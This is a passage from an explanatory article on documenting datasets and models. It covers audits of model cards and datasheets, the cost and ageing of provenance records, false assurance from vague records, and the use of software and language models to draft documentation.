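| *Learning From the Best* | 18 popular model cards | Any discussion of intended use, limitations, risks or misuse | Only in general terms |
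| Heger and colleagues | 11 datasheets from one company | How detailed the answers were | Not checked separately |
| Review of COVID-19 models | 37 deep-learning papers | Among other things, patients' demographics | Partly; missing in 26 papers |

The COVID-19 review comes closest to what a user needs, because it checked for a specific fact that determines where a model will work. An audit of satellite datasets could similarly check for the seven facts in the earlier table, such as dates and labelling methods. It would count a record as complete only if a user could tell from it whether the data include, for example, cloudy images from January.

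Developers of large models publish much less about their data than the builders of BigEarthNet did. Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index assesses such models from the outside, including how open their developers are about training data. Because the index measures disclosure, a developer could score well by honestly describing a narrow dataset, even though the model would still fail on data unlike it.

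### Costs and outdated records

Most participants in the study by Heger and colleagues spent between half an hour and three hours on the exercise. Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues cite a longer estimate, six to 24 hours, for preparing a template for FactSheets, a format for documenting AI systems.

Whether a provenance record is worth writing depends on how many people use the dataset. If a record takes ten hours to write and saves each user two hours of investigation, five users together save as much time as the builder spent. The builder does all the work, though, while the users benefit. A missing record does little harm if nobody downloads the dataset, but builders don't know in advance which datasets will become popular, and by the time they find out, they may have forgotten what they excluded.

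A dataset builder with little time can first record the facts that nobody could recover later, such as the exclusion rule, the number of rejected images and the definitions of the labels. Writing these down on the day of the download might take 15 minutes. Dates, locations and class frequencies can wait, because anyone with the files can get them later.

Records can also go out of date. One interview participant said that a two-year-old datasheet would not inspire much confidence. Age is a serious problem for the record of a dataset that grows every day, but less so for that of a fixed one, since the cloud limit of a dataset from 2019 will always be the same. The record only has to identify the version it describes, and it can do this with a checksum, a short code calculated from a file's contents. If somebody changes the pixel values, the checksum changes too, and a program can warn the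 user that the record no longer matches the files.

Corrections are harder to distribute because old copies keep circulating. Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues mention falsified clinical-trial data that other researchers were still citing uncritically 11 years after the retraction. A builder who finds an error in a dataset can fix the record on the original site, but people who got the data from a copy under another name, such as the "Mooney" pneumonia images, may never learn of the correction.

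### False assurance

A record can also make people trust a model when they shouldn't. Five of the 27 participants in the 2021 study by Anik and Bunt said that the mere existence of a description of the data made them trust the systems more, because they saw it as evidence that the organisation was being open. One engineer in Boyd's study at first took the datasheet as a sign that others had already discussed the concerns, but went on to read it critically.

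The other 22 participants said their trust depended on what the description said. One pointed out that being honest about a system's specifications does not make them good. Since every participant received descriptions, the study can't show whether these raised or lowered trust overall, but it suggests that vague records are the most likely to mislead. A reader who sees that the builders rejected every tile with 1% cloud or more has a reason to hesitate, while a description that says only "high-quality satellite imagery" seems just as open but gives no reason for doubt.

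Builders can reduce the danger by listing absent or unknown conditions near the top of the record, where hurried readers will see them. Important decisions still require a local test, however good the record looks. About 40% of the participants said they would read a description more carefully if the system mattered more, so records may get closer attention where errors would do the most harm. But the participants were predicting their own behavior, and they may act differently under time pressure.

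### What software can write

Automation could reduce the work of writing records and keep them current, and it was one of the things interviewees most often wanted. Of the 51 tools in the 2026 review, 25 relied on people to write the record, 17 combined human input with software, and nine were almost fully automatic. One of the tools takes less than a minute to process a document.

Newer tools use language models to draft the text. *MetaGAI* (2026) is a benchmark for testing how well these models write model cards and data cards. *BenchmarkCards* (2024) reports feedback on generated cards from more than 25 creators of language-model benchmarks, who largely confirmed that the cards were accurate. The creators were well placed to judge because they already knew what the cards should contain, which an ordinary user would not.

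A language model that drafts a card from a paper can fill in the cloud limit if the paper gives one. If it doesn't, the model should leave the field empty, but it may instead invent a plausible figure, such as 10%, that a reader can't distinguish from a real one. Somebody who knows the dataset therefore has to check the draft. Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues observe that automation often moves work to other people without removing it.

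Software can record more about a dataset during collection than afterwards. A program that scans a finished folder can't detect which images are missing, but the program that downloads the images can save its search settings and count the tiles it skips because of cloud. The builders would get an accurate record of the exclusion rule without writing anything. They would still have to explain the reason for the rule, which is useful. Heger and colleagues warn that full automation would conflict with the aim of making people think about their data.

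Software can also prompt people to read records. In Boyd's experiment, seven engineers named an ethical problem only when the interviewer asked about one, so a well-timed question may be as useful as a document. Boyd suggests asking such questions at irregular intervals, because people may answer a routine question with a habitual "no". Before a download, a website that offers a crop classifier could ask where and in which months the user plans to apply it, and look up the answers in the record. The agency in Assis would enter its location and November to January, and would see that only 160 of the 8,000 training patches come from that season.
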